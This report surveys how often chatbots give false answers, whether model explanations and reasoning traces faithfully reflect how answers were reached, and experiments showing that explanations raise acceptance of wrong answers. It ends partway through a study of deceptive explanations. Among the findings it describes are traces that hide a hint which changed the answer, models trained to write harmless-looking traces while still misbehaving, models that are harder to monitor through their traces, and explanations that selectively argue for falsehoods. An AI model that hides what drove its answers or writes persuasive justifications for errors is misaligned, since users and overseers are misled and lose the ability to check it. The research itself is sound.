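# Checking language model answers against independent sources and constraining the explanations models write

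## What are the two controls, and what problem are they meant to solve?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word from the words before it. Developers train it on a very large body of writing and then train it further to follow instructions. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on such models, and many of them also search the web before they answer. Predicting the next word does not involve checking whether the resulting statement is true. *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue*, a guide from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, explains that a model trained on both sound articles and baseless conspiracy theories can reproduce either. Because the same process produces true and false sentences, both tend to sound equally assured. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin,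 2026), a review of experiments on how people use AI advice, likewise notes that right and wrong answers can be similarly fluent, confident and coherent.

A false output, often called a hallucination, is a statement by a model that is untrue or that its cited source does not support, whatever the cause. Models usually explain their answers, and they explain false answers as readily as true ones. Researchers and regulators have proposed two controls. Independent verification means checking an answer against evidence or a procedure whose errors do not come from the model that gave the answer. An explanation constraint is a rule on whether a model may explain its answer, what the explanation may draw on, or what form it must take.

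### How often chatbots are wrong

No single error rate describes chatbots in 2026. The rate depends on the product, the subject and even the language of the question.

Over five months, Full Fact (2026) asked several Gemini models, ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok about fake content and false claims circulating online, and recorded 39 major errors. Many involved pictures and video. ChatGPT, Grok and two Gemini models all accepted as real an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, and the two Gemini models repeated the mistake after Full Fact published its correction. Full Fact did not give the total number of questions, so the error rate is unknown. Google and OpenAI objected that Full Fact had tested the models through the API, the interface that software developers use.

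NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a more encouraging test by the American public broadcaster and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question (did this happen?) and one that assumed the falsehood was true (why did this happen?). They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. An answer counted as a debunking only if it corrected the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim accurately in the body and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots did this about three quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

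The AI summaries that search engines place above their results did worse. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. NPR also counted how often each tool left a falsehood entirely unchallenged. The summaries did so more often than the first page of ordinary search links, and chatbots did so less often. Google disagreed with the method, saying the questions were rare and that many "failed" responses still gave useful context and links.

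Chatbots can do worse on routine questions than on propaganda. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes a later NPR report on seven AI tools, which the Dewey Square Group tested for a nonprofit before the American elections in November. Of the tools' answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead voters, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. Claude's answers were outdated or inaccurate one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

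A broader test of news questions produced higher figures. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots, and that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one false claim in 25% of Gemini's answers, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. Claude also had the highest average score for source quality, so a reader who judged its answers by the reputation of the sites they cited would have overestimated their accuracy. Many of the finance mistakes were small errors in exact details, such as a share price off by a few dollars or a date off by a day, which careful reading alone would not reveal.

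The language of the question also matters. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that 11 AI tools repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time when asked in Mandarin and 24% of the time when asked in English.

Some headline figures measure something other than false output. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which leaves users uninformed but does not give them a new false belief.

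Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* gives perhaps the fairest general picture. Full Fact staff asked several leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehoods around the more sensitive civic topics. But the models presented outdated figures as current and described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Users who have received many good answers in a row have little reason to suspect that the next one is wrong.

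### One false answer, and what each control would do to it

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The chatbot says yes, and adds that Brazil is by far the continent's largest country, covers nearly half of its land and has more than 200 million inhabitants, about four times as many as Colombia, the next most populous. Researchers have used this question in an experiment on whether explanations lead people to accept false answers.

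The answer is false, since Brazil's share is about half. But everything in the explanation is true, and a reader who already knows some of those facts may therefore find the answer more believable. The explanation leaves out the continent's total population, the one figure that would show the answer is wrong.

In independent verification, a verifier (the person, model or program that decides whether a claim is supported) would ignore the explanation and compare the claim about two thirds with population figures from a source other than the chatbot. If the figures did not support the claim, the verifier could correct the answer, withhold it or attach a warning.

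A check can be partly independent. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he usually gets a better response by asking a chatbot to take a second look at the evidence and the sources. The web pages it consults may well be independent of it, but the same model that made the first mistake still interprets them.

An explanation constraint would keep the chatbot's "yes" but change the explanation beneath it. A strict rule might forbid any explanation, so the user would see only the answer. Another rule might allow only reasons that come with a quotation from a named source. A third might require any claim about a share to state the part, the whole and the result of dividing one by the other. The chatbot would then have to give a figure for the continent, and the user could see that the division does not come to two thirds. The constraint changes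 what the user has to judge the answer by, but the user still has to decide whether the answer is right.

In this report, "explanation", "rationale" and "justification" all mean any text that a model writes to support its answer. Many recent models also produce a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text written before the answer. Depending on the product, users see the trace in full, in summary or not at all. Treating the trace as a record of how the model reached its answer requires separate evidence, even though its position makes it look like one.

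### Relying too much and relying too little

Both controls target reliance, which means acting on a model's answer or adopting it as one's own. Reliance differs from trust, which is an attitude. A person may distrust a chatbot and still copy its answer because a deadline is ten minutes away. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the answer is right and whether the user accepts it.

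| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance includes accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. The user who believes the chatbot's wrong answer about Brazil is overrelying on it, while a user who rejects its correct answer about Peru because of that mistake is underrelying.

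A control that merely makes people more suspicious leads them to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and this can do harm. Suppose a user sees 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, cannot tell them apart, and accepts 90% of each kind. The user wrongly accepts 18 answers (overreliance) and wrongly rejects 8 (underreliance), for a total of 26 mistakes. If a stern warning lowers acceptance to 60% for both kinds, overreliance falls from 18 cases to 12, and the warning would look successful in a study that measured only overreliance. But underreliance rises from 8 cases to 32, which brings the total number of mistakes to 44.

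Let *p* be the share of answers that are right and *a* the share that the user accepts, regardless of which are right. The share of appropriate decisions (accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones) is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*), which changes with *a* at the rate 2*p* − 1. When more than half of the answers are right, accepting fewer answers across the board therefore lowers the share of appropriate decisions.

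The count treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they often are not. If accepting a wrong answer is *c* times as bad as rejecting a right one, blanket distrust helps only when *c* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). In the example this threshold is 4, which a wrong drug dose might easily exceed but a wrong fact about Brazil in a pub quiz would not. Blanket distrust is therefore reasonable in some settings, though even there a control that helped people pick out the wrong answers would do better.

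Experiments suggest that the worry is a practical one. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Bo and colleagues in which 400 people solved reasoning and estimation problems with advice from a language model. The researchers tested three measures, including a standing disclaimer. All three reduced overreliance in at least some conditions but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. Avoiding chatbots may also mean missing useful information. In an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as people who used a search engine, even when the researchers had instructed the chatbot to be more persuasive. That finding covers four political issues and may not apply to topics such as voting deadlines, but it is evidence against the idea that users are safest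 when they believe nothing a chatbot tells them.

### Doubting, checking and acting

A person who reads a false answer could stop at several points before relying on it. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may be inaccurate or need checking), verification (checking it against one or more other sources) and reliance (whether the answer affects what the person decides). They complain, with some justification, that studies conflate the three. Nearly every experiment in their review measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly, so when people accepted fewer answers, researchers often inferred that they had become more doubtful.

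These steps don't always follow from one another. Someone may doubt an answer without checking it. Liu and colleagues, whose work the review summarises, logged the behaviour of 77 people using a language model that the researchers had seeded with plausible misinformation. The heavy overreliers had a habit of hesitating over a false statement and then accepting it. Someone may also reject an answer out of general suspicion without finding an error in it.

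A check can fail. Someone who doubts the answer about Brazil might look up the country's population, confirm that it is above 200 million, and stop there. They would miss the error because the explanation directed them to a true figure that does not settle the question. Blanchard and colleagues therefore want researchers to record attempted and successful verification separately. A link to a source may make people more likely to attempt a check without making them more likely to complete it correctly.

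### What makes a control a governance measure

Checking a fact, such as Brazil's population, becomes a governance measure when someone with authority over the model, the product or the work requires others to do it. A person who looks it up out of curiosity is only being careful.

The model's developer is the nearest such authority. In its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI instructs the assistant to focus on evidence-based information from reliable sources, according to the passage it cited to NPR. An organisation that deploys a chatbot can go further, for example by restricting it to approved documents or having staff review some answers before customers see them. Blanchard and colleagues call these system-side responses because they act before the user sees the answer. Disclaimers, source links and signs of uncertainty are user-side responses, which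 work only if the user acts on them.

Regulators, courts and professions can impose duties on developers, deployers and users. The European Union's AI Act includes a duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for misleading information from its website chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same site. Judges in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing documents with invented citations, because the lawyers had failed to check them.

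Outside testers can change a product even without such authority. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for those questions, though Microsoft was free to leave the summaries as they were.

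## Does a model's explanation show how it reached its answer?

A chatbot's explanation of its answer reads like a report of how it reached that answer. The answer may or may not be correct, and the explanation may or may not be faithful (it reports what actually produced the answer) or plausible (readers find it convincing). None of these three properties guarantees another.

### Correct, faithful, plausible

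Researchers who traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, a stored estimate of what a number near 36 plus a number near 60 comes to. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. Column addition is a plausible method and gives the right result, but the description left out part of what the model did. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount the case in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a survey of the evidence against reading explanations as records of reasoning.

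An explanation can also be faithful when the answer is wrong, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026). Barez and colleagues imagine a model that has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, where the prompt contains the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32". The explanation would be unfaithful if the model copied the 32 and presented it as its own addition. It would be faithful if the model wrote that it took the total from the prompt, even though the correct perimeter is 30 cm.

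An explanation's plausibility is separate from its faithfulness and from the correctness of the answer. "I picked B because the last six answers were B" could be a faithful account of a lucky guess, but it would convince nobody. Barez and colleagues also describe traces that miscalculate the triangle's longest side as 16, then use the correct value of 13 without comment and reach the right perimeter. A careful reader who noticed the 16 might well reject a correct answer. Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson when a doctor would notice the flaw.

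Many researchers don't ask whether reasoning traces are faithful. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on reasoning traces and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that traces show how the model reasons. 14 of the 35 medical papers did.

### Planting a hint

Nobody has a list of a model's real reasons to hold up against its explanation. Researchers get round this by adding a cause of their own and checking whether the explanation mentions it. The usual procedure, as Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets it out, has four steps:

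1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer.
2. Put the same question again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Count how many explanations in those cases disclose the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of changed answers whose explanations disclose the hint. If a hint changes 30 out of 100 answers, and the explanations disclose it in 12 of those 30, the rate is 40%. The other 70 questions are excluded because the hint had no visible effect on their answers.

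Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023 with a subtler cue. They arranged the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

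Those models predate today's reasoning models, which write a trace before they answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in about 39%. Young notes that unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long trace is not a sign of honesty. Training that rewards well-behaved traces is not an easy remedy, because in an experiment cited by Barez and colleagues, models trained this way learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing to misbehave.

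Young's own test covered 12 open-weight reasoning models (models that anyone can download) and 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the traces disclosed the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. The kind of hint mattered about as much as the model. Traces disclosed 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. Ordinary users refer to earlier answers far more often than to stolen answer keys.

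A user who reads only the final answer learns even less. Using a cruder keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only about 28.6% of answer texts. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but short justifications of an option may simply leave such things out by convention.

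### How far to trust the test

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints 39% of the time in Anthropic's version, 59% in one by James Chua and Owain Evans, and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference from Anthropic's result to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of disclosure. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The lowest figure came from a model that judged whether the trace had relied on the hint, the middle one from a search for telltale words, and the highest from a combination of word search and model judges. A faithfulness percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was scored. In every test, though, reasoning models often left out something that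 had changed their answer.

The test also covers only the one cause the researchers planted, so a high rate does not establish that the other steps in the trace mattered, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. A low rate may understate how faithful the traces are, because no explanation lists everything that influenced an answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

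Other methods don't rely on what the trace mentions. Researchers can delete a step and see whether the answer changes. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers removed the step "144 = 12 × 12". Researchers can also measure activity inside the model. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin that used measurements made before the model began writing its trace. These measurements predicted the model's use of a hint as accurately as a second model did after reading the whole trace. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often go on writing long after they have settled on an answer. In those cases, much of the trace is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one written after the answer is fixed, even though the trace appears before the answer on the screen.

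Models that grade texts have the same weakness, which matters because some checking systems use a model as the verifier. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave model judges the same pairs of summaries and changed only the labels, for example by swapping which summary was labelled as a language model's. The judges' verdicts and stated reasons both shifted with the labels.

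### Sarkar's argument that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, gives a reason to expect results like these. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model writes the explanation just as it wrote the output, by predicting one word after another. A true account of how the model produced the output would have to refer to the training data, the model's parameters or the internal activity behind the output. If the model cannot draw on that information while it writes, the explanation cannot reflect it. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may change the wording of both, but it does not give the model better access to that information. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside what they appear to explain.

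Sarkar gives the example of New York lawyers who filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real. It replied that they were, and that they could be found in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. This reply came from the same source as the original error, and a search of either database would have shown that it was false.

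Sarkar proposes that whenever a chatbot is asked for an explanation, it should say that it is "incapable of explaining my own behaviour" and then give arguments for and against its previous answer. He also favours tools that help people check the output, such as links to web sources or, for a spreadsheet formula, a description generated by a separate program of what the formula does. He did not test the disclaimer, and his supporting evidence comes from related subjects, such as studies in which guiding questions improved reading comprehension. The standing disclaimer in Bo and colleagues' trial had disappointing results, which is a reason to doubt that Sarkar's would work.

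The argument depends on its "if" clause. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without observing their own behaviour. Philosophers call this privileged access, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for it in language models as mixed. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that a model's judgments about grammar matched its internal probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) notes that similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage of self-report. So "cannot" is probably too strong, though experiments have so far found only patchy access.

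### Credit for rationales, but not for explanations

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, a position paper from May (Wang, 2026), makes a similar argument about models used to explain human choices. Suppose a person turns down a fair bet, and a model attributes this to a dislike of losses. Wang separates three claims that researchers often conflate. Accurate predictions show that the model can predict choices, and favourable judgments from readers show that it can write plausible rationales. To claim that the model explains the choice, researchers need evidence that its account tracks what shaped the decision, and Wang argues that the evidence usually offered does not show this. A system that predicted well and then attached a persuasive story would score just as well on many existing evaluations.

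Wang says that to earn the stronger credit, researchers should name exactly what they claim to explain (here, sensitivity to losses) and use a test that a model would fail if it were only telling a plausible story. For instance, they might reframe the bet as a gain and see whether people's choices change as the explanation implies. They should also limit the claim to the tasks and populations they have tested.

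The paper is about accounts of people, but the standard also applies easily to a model's accounts of its own answers. A chatbot that can write a good justification for its answer about Brazil hasn't thereby shown how it reached that answer.

### What explanations can still tell an observer

On hard problems, a model may need to write out intermediate steps to reach the answer, and the trace is then part of what produces it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with disguised hints, such as hints a model could use only after working out a long multiplication. The models tended to write out the working even when they could have managed without doing so, at least when nobody had told them to conceal it. This may help explain the low disclosure rates for simpler hints. Deferring to a professor takes no working, so a model can do it without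 mentioning it in the trace. Recalling a fact also takes little working, which suggests that explanations of plain factual answers deserve particular caution.

The benefit of writing a trace doesn't always come from its content. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after producing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. Newer models may also need the trace less. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra substantially harder to monitor through its trace than earlier models, and able to do many more tasks without one. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its traces remain legible and informative, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. A monitor needs only some sign of misbehaviour in the trace,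 which is less than faithfulness requires, so the trend is discouraging for anyone who hoped to use traces as full explanations. Most of these findings come from the developers' own private tests.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of explanations. It tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. For example, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the predictions have accuracy *A*₀ without the explanation and *A*₁ with it, the score is (*A*₁ − *A*₀)/(1 − *A*₀), the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered. A rise from 70% to 79% gives a score of 0.3.

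Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so every model's explanations helped on average. They also scored higher than explanations a different model wrote for the same answer, but only by 0.02 to 0.04. The different model's explanations therefore provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit without access to the first model's workings, which fits the idea that models have slight privileged access to their own workings.

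Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved, again killing the men. The experiment used models as the observers and two-way choices mostly built from tables of data, so it doesn't show how much a person learns from a free-form answer.

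Herrewijnen and colleagues (July 2026) propose also testing whether an explanation is actionable, meaning that it helps someone make a better-informed decision. They are critical of existing faithfulness tests. A model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, or change its answer when a comma is removed, so a changed answer is weaker evidence of a hint's influence than it seems. They still want explanations to be faithful, because they think nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

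That is hard to reconcile with one of Herrewijnen and colleagues' own examples, a system that sets out the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leaves the decision to the doctor. The doctor can weigh that evidence whether or not it influenced the model, as long as it is real and relevant. They suggest experiments that compare people's decisions with and without explanations, but have not run any.

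### Why faithfulness cannot replace checking

Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not show that the answer is true. Suppose the chatbot's explanation of its answer about Brazil reported exactly how the model had produced it. The model had recalled populations of 210 million for Brazil and 300 million for South America, and had divided the first by the second. The result is 70%, which is more than two thirds. The arithmetic is correct, but South America has more than 400 million inhabitants, and nothing in the explanation would reveal the mistake. A faithful explanation would still be useful because it would show a verifier which figure to check, but the verifier would need to check it against a source other than the model.

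## Do explanations lead people to accept false answers?

In most experiments that compare the same AI answers with and without explanations, people accept more false answers when they read the explanations. They tend to accept more right answers too, so the net effect depends on how often the system is wrong and how harmful its errors are. The main exception is logic questions, where readers could check the explanation against a passage they had been given.

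The explanations in these experiments were ordinary supporting text, and nobody checked whether they were faithful. Readers often assume that they are. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine of them took its replies as a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers, while three who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and the person ended up agreeing with it in nine of those. Offering people follow-up prompts, such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong", barely helped. People kept their answer in 44 of 47 cases, often with more confidence.

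### Eight versions of an answer

Sixteen people are too few to separate the effect of an explanation from everything else in a conversation, so Kim and colleagues followed up with a controlled experiment on 308 American adults. The question about Brazil's share of South America's population comes from this experiment. Each person answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, and saw one response per question from a fictitious model called Theta. The response contained the answer alone, the answer with an explanation, the answer with three clickable sources, or the answer with both. Each person saw each format twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Nobody told participants that Theta was wrong half the time, and the instructions asked them not to search the web.

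ChatGPT wrote the explanations. To get explanations of wrong answers, the researchers asked it why the wrong answer was correct, and they found the results similar to what it wrote when they asked only the question. The figures below show how often people's final answer matched Theta's.

| Theta's response | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
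| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Adding an explanation to a bare answer raised acceptance by 11 percentage points when Theta was right, a statistically significant rise, and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The main analysis did not test the second rise on its own, but it found no significant difference between the two. The simplest reading is that explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was significant.

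In the table, people accepted bare answers more often when the answers were wrong, because of how the researchers chose the questions. They wrote 32 questions from two *National Geographic Kids* books of strange facts, tried them on 50 people, and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. On questions like these, the false answer sounds more plausible than the true one. The 78.2% acceptance rate is therefore a poor guide to how often people accept false answers in general, and it left limited room for an explanation to raise acceptance.

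Participants could not tell good explanations from bad ones by reading them: on a seven-point scale, they rated the justification at 5.52 when Theta was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations of wrong answers also raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.47, and cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%. This drop may be the most worrying result for anyone who hopes users will check answers, because a follow-up question is often the first step towards finding an error.

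Overall, Theta's users still gave slightly more correct final answers with an explanation (47.7%) than without one (44.5%), even though half of Theta's answers were wrong. Explanations helped more on right answers than they hurt on wrong ones. If the same acceptance rates held for a model that was right 80% of the time, the figures would be 66.0% with an explanation and 58.1% without. In that case, accepting a wrong answer would have to be nearly ten times as bad as rejecting a right one before the explanation did more harm than good. This is only an illustration, because the acceptance rates might well change with a more accurate model.

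### Contradictions in plain sight

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were supposed to support. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share just under half. In another, it wrote that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

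People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with contradictory explanations, even though those explanations refuted the answers, and 83.3% of those that came with consistent ones. Without an explanation, they accepted about 73%, averaging over responses with and without sources. The contradictory explanations lowered the average acceptance rate for wrong answers with explanations. People seem to accept a false answer about ten points more often when it has a consistent explanation than when it has none. Some of that gap could reflect differences between the questions, since all the contradictions came from only three of them.

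A model can avoid this kind of exposure by omitting the figure that would reveal the error, as in the earlier example about Brazil, which never gave the continent's total population. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) found that language models often do something similar when asked to explain a wrong answer. They reframe the question or select details that favour the answer, and these explanations convinced both human readers and other models acting as judges.

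Participants could also have found the error by opening a source, but 189 of the 308 in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never did. Another 45 opened at least one source on all four occasions when Theta provided them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources and ignored them. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be because more careful people were more likely to open sources. Although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, people who opened one were still wrong nearly two thirds of the time.

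### Rejecting good proposals at MIT Solve

Trivia questions have little at stake, and participants had no expertise in them. A field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for ventures with a social purpose, tested people on work that resembled their own. Of the 228 evaluators, 72 were experts, drawn from the organisation's staff, sponsors and reviewers. The evaluators screened 48 real entries to a competition on global health equity and made 3,002 decisions about whether an entry should advance. They made some decisions alone and others with a pass-or-fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, which came with or without a written rationale. A panel of four experts set the benchmark for a good decision.

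The researchers have changed their interpretation of the experiment. An early account, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reported that evaluators followed GPT-4's recommendations on subjective criteria 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale, but that the rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria. It also reported that when GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale to examine.

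*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later and less hopeful version of the paper, found that rationales increased compliance but did not lead to better decisions than bare recommendations. In that version, evaluators with either kind of AI help still outperformed those working alone. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the newest version concludes that bare recommendations improved decisions and that recommendations with narratives did not. The two later versions differ on whether explained recommendations beat no AI at all, but in both, adding explanations did not improve decisions.

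The newest version attributes this to a loss of productive overrides, in which the evaluator recognises that the model's recommendation is bad and goes against it. Suppose GPT-4 recommends failing a proposal for a cheap diagnostic device because it has no plan for reaching rural clinics. An evaluator who saw only the word "fail" might read the application to find out why, and discover a good plan. An evaluator who has already read a fluent paragraph about the missing plan has less reason to look. According to the paper, as quoted by Wright, narratives work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

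The effect was strongest when GPT-4 recommended rejection. Explanations made evaluators more willing to follow that recommendation, so they let through fewer weak proposals but turned down substantially more promising ones. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the research by the consultancy Okoone, gives two reasons. People weigh negative information more heavily than positive information, and a rejection is easier to defend because it commits nobody to spending money. The explanation also gives evaluators arguments they can use to defend the rejection.

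Wrong rejections also matter more than wrong approvals at this stage of a competition, because a weak proposal that gets through the first round is evaluated again, while a rejected one usually isn't.

Okoone also reports that evaluators agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time whether or not it gave an explanation, compared with 54% when they could not see its recommendation. The explanations changed which recommendations people followed but, if those figures are right, had little effect on how often they followed them overall. An organisation that monitored only the overall agreement rate would have missed this change.

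A "false" recommendation here means one that four experts disagreed with. Judging the promise of an early-stage venture is much less certain than looking up Brazil's population, and the experts may sometimes have been wrong.

### Turning up the persuasion

If fluent arguments make people stop checking, more persuasive explanations should do more damage. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this on 320 people. Half judged from a short table of personal details whether someone earned more than a certain income, and the other half judged whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Depending on the group, the prediction came alone or with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. After each of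 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but neither prediction held. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, while reliance did. Only the neutral explanations clearly increased reliance, though the increase for the somewhat persuasive ones fell just short of significance. Reliance tapered off for the most persuasive explanations, perhaps because readers found their exaggerated language unconvincing. People also took much longer to decide after reading those.

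Reliance rose but accuracy did not change, which is surprising because, by the formula given earlier (2*p* − 1, with *p* = 0.7), ten extra points of indiscriminate reliance should add four points of accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance occurred when GPT-4o was wrong, which would cancel the gain. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling when to ignore it.

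This analysis was not part of the original plan, and the experiment may have been too small to detect a gain in accuracy. If reliance rose by only five points, the expected gain would be two points, which an experiment with 80 people per type of explanation could easily miss. The experiment does show that plain, neutral explanations moved people towards the model's prediction without any visible benefit to their decisions. Toning down the rhetoric may not remove this effect, since the neutral explanations had no persuasive rhetoric.

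### Explanations written to deceive

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations that deliberately argued for falsehoods, whereas those at MIT Solve and in the income and student tasks were meant to help. Each of the 589 participants rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from "definitely false" to "definitely true". An AI system then told them whether each statement was true or false, sometimes deceptively. One group saw only this verdict, and another also saw an explanation for it. Participants could then revise their ratings, which let the researchers measure how much the AI had changed each person's opinion.

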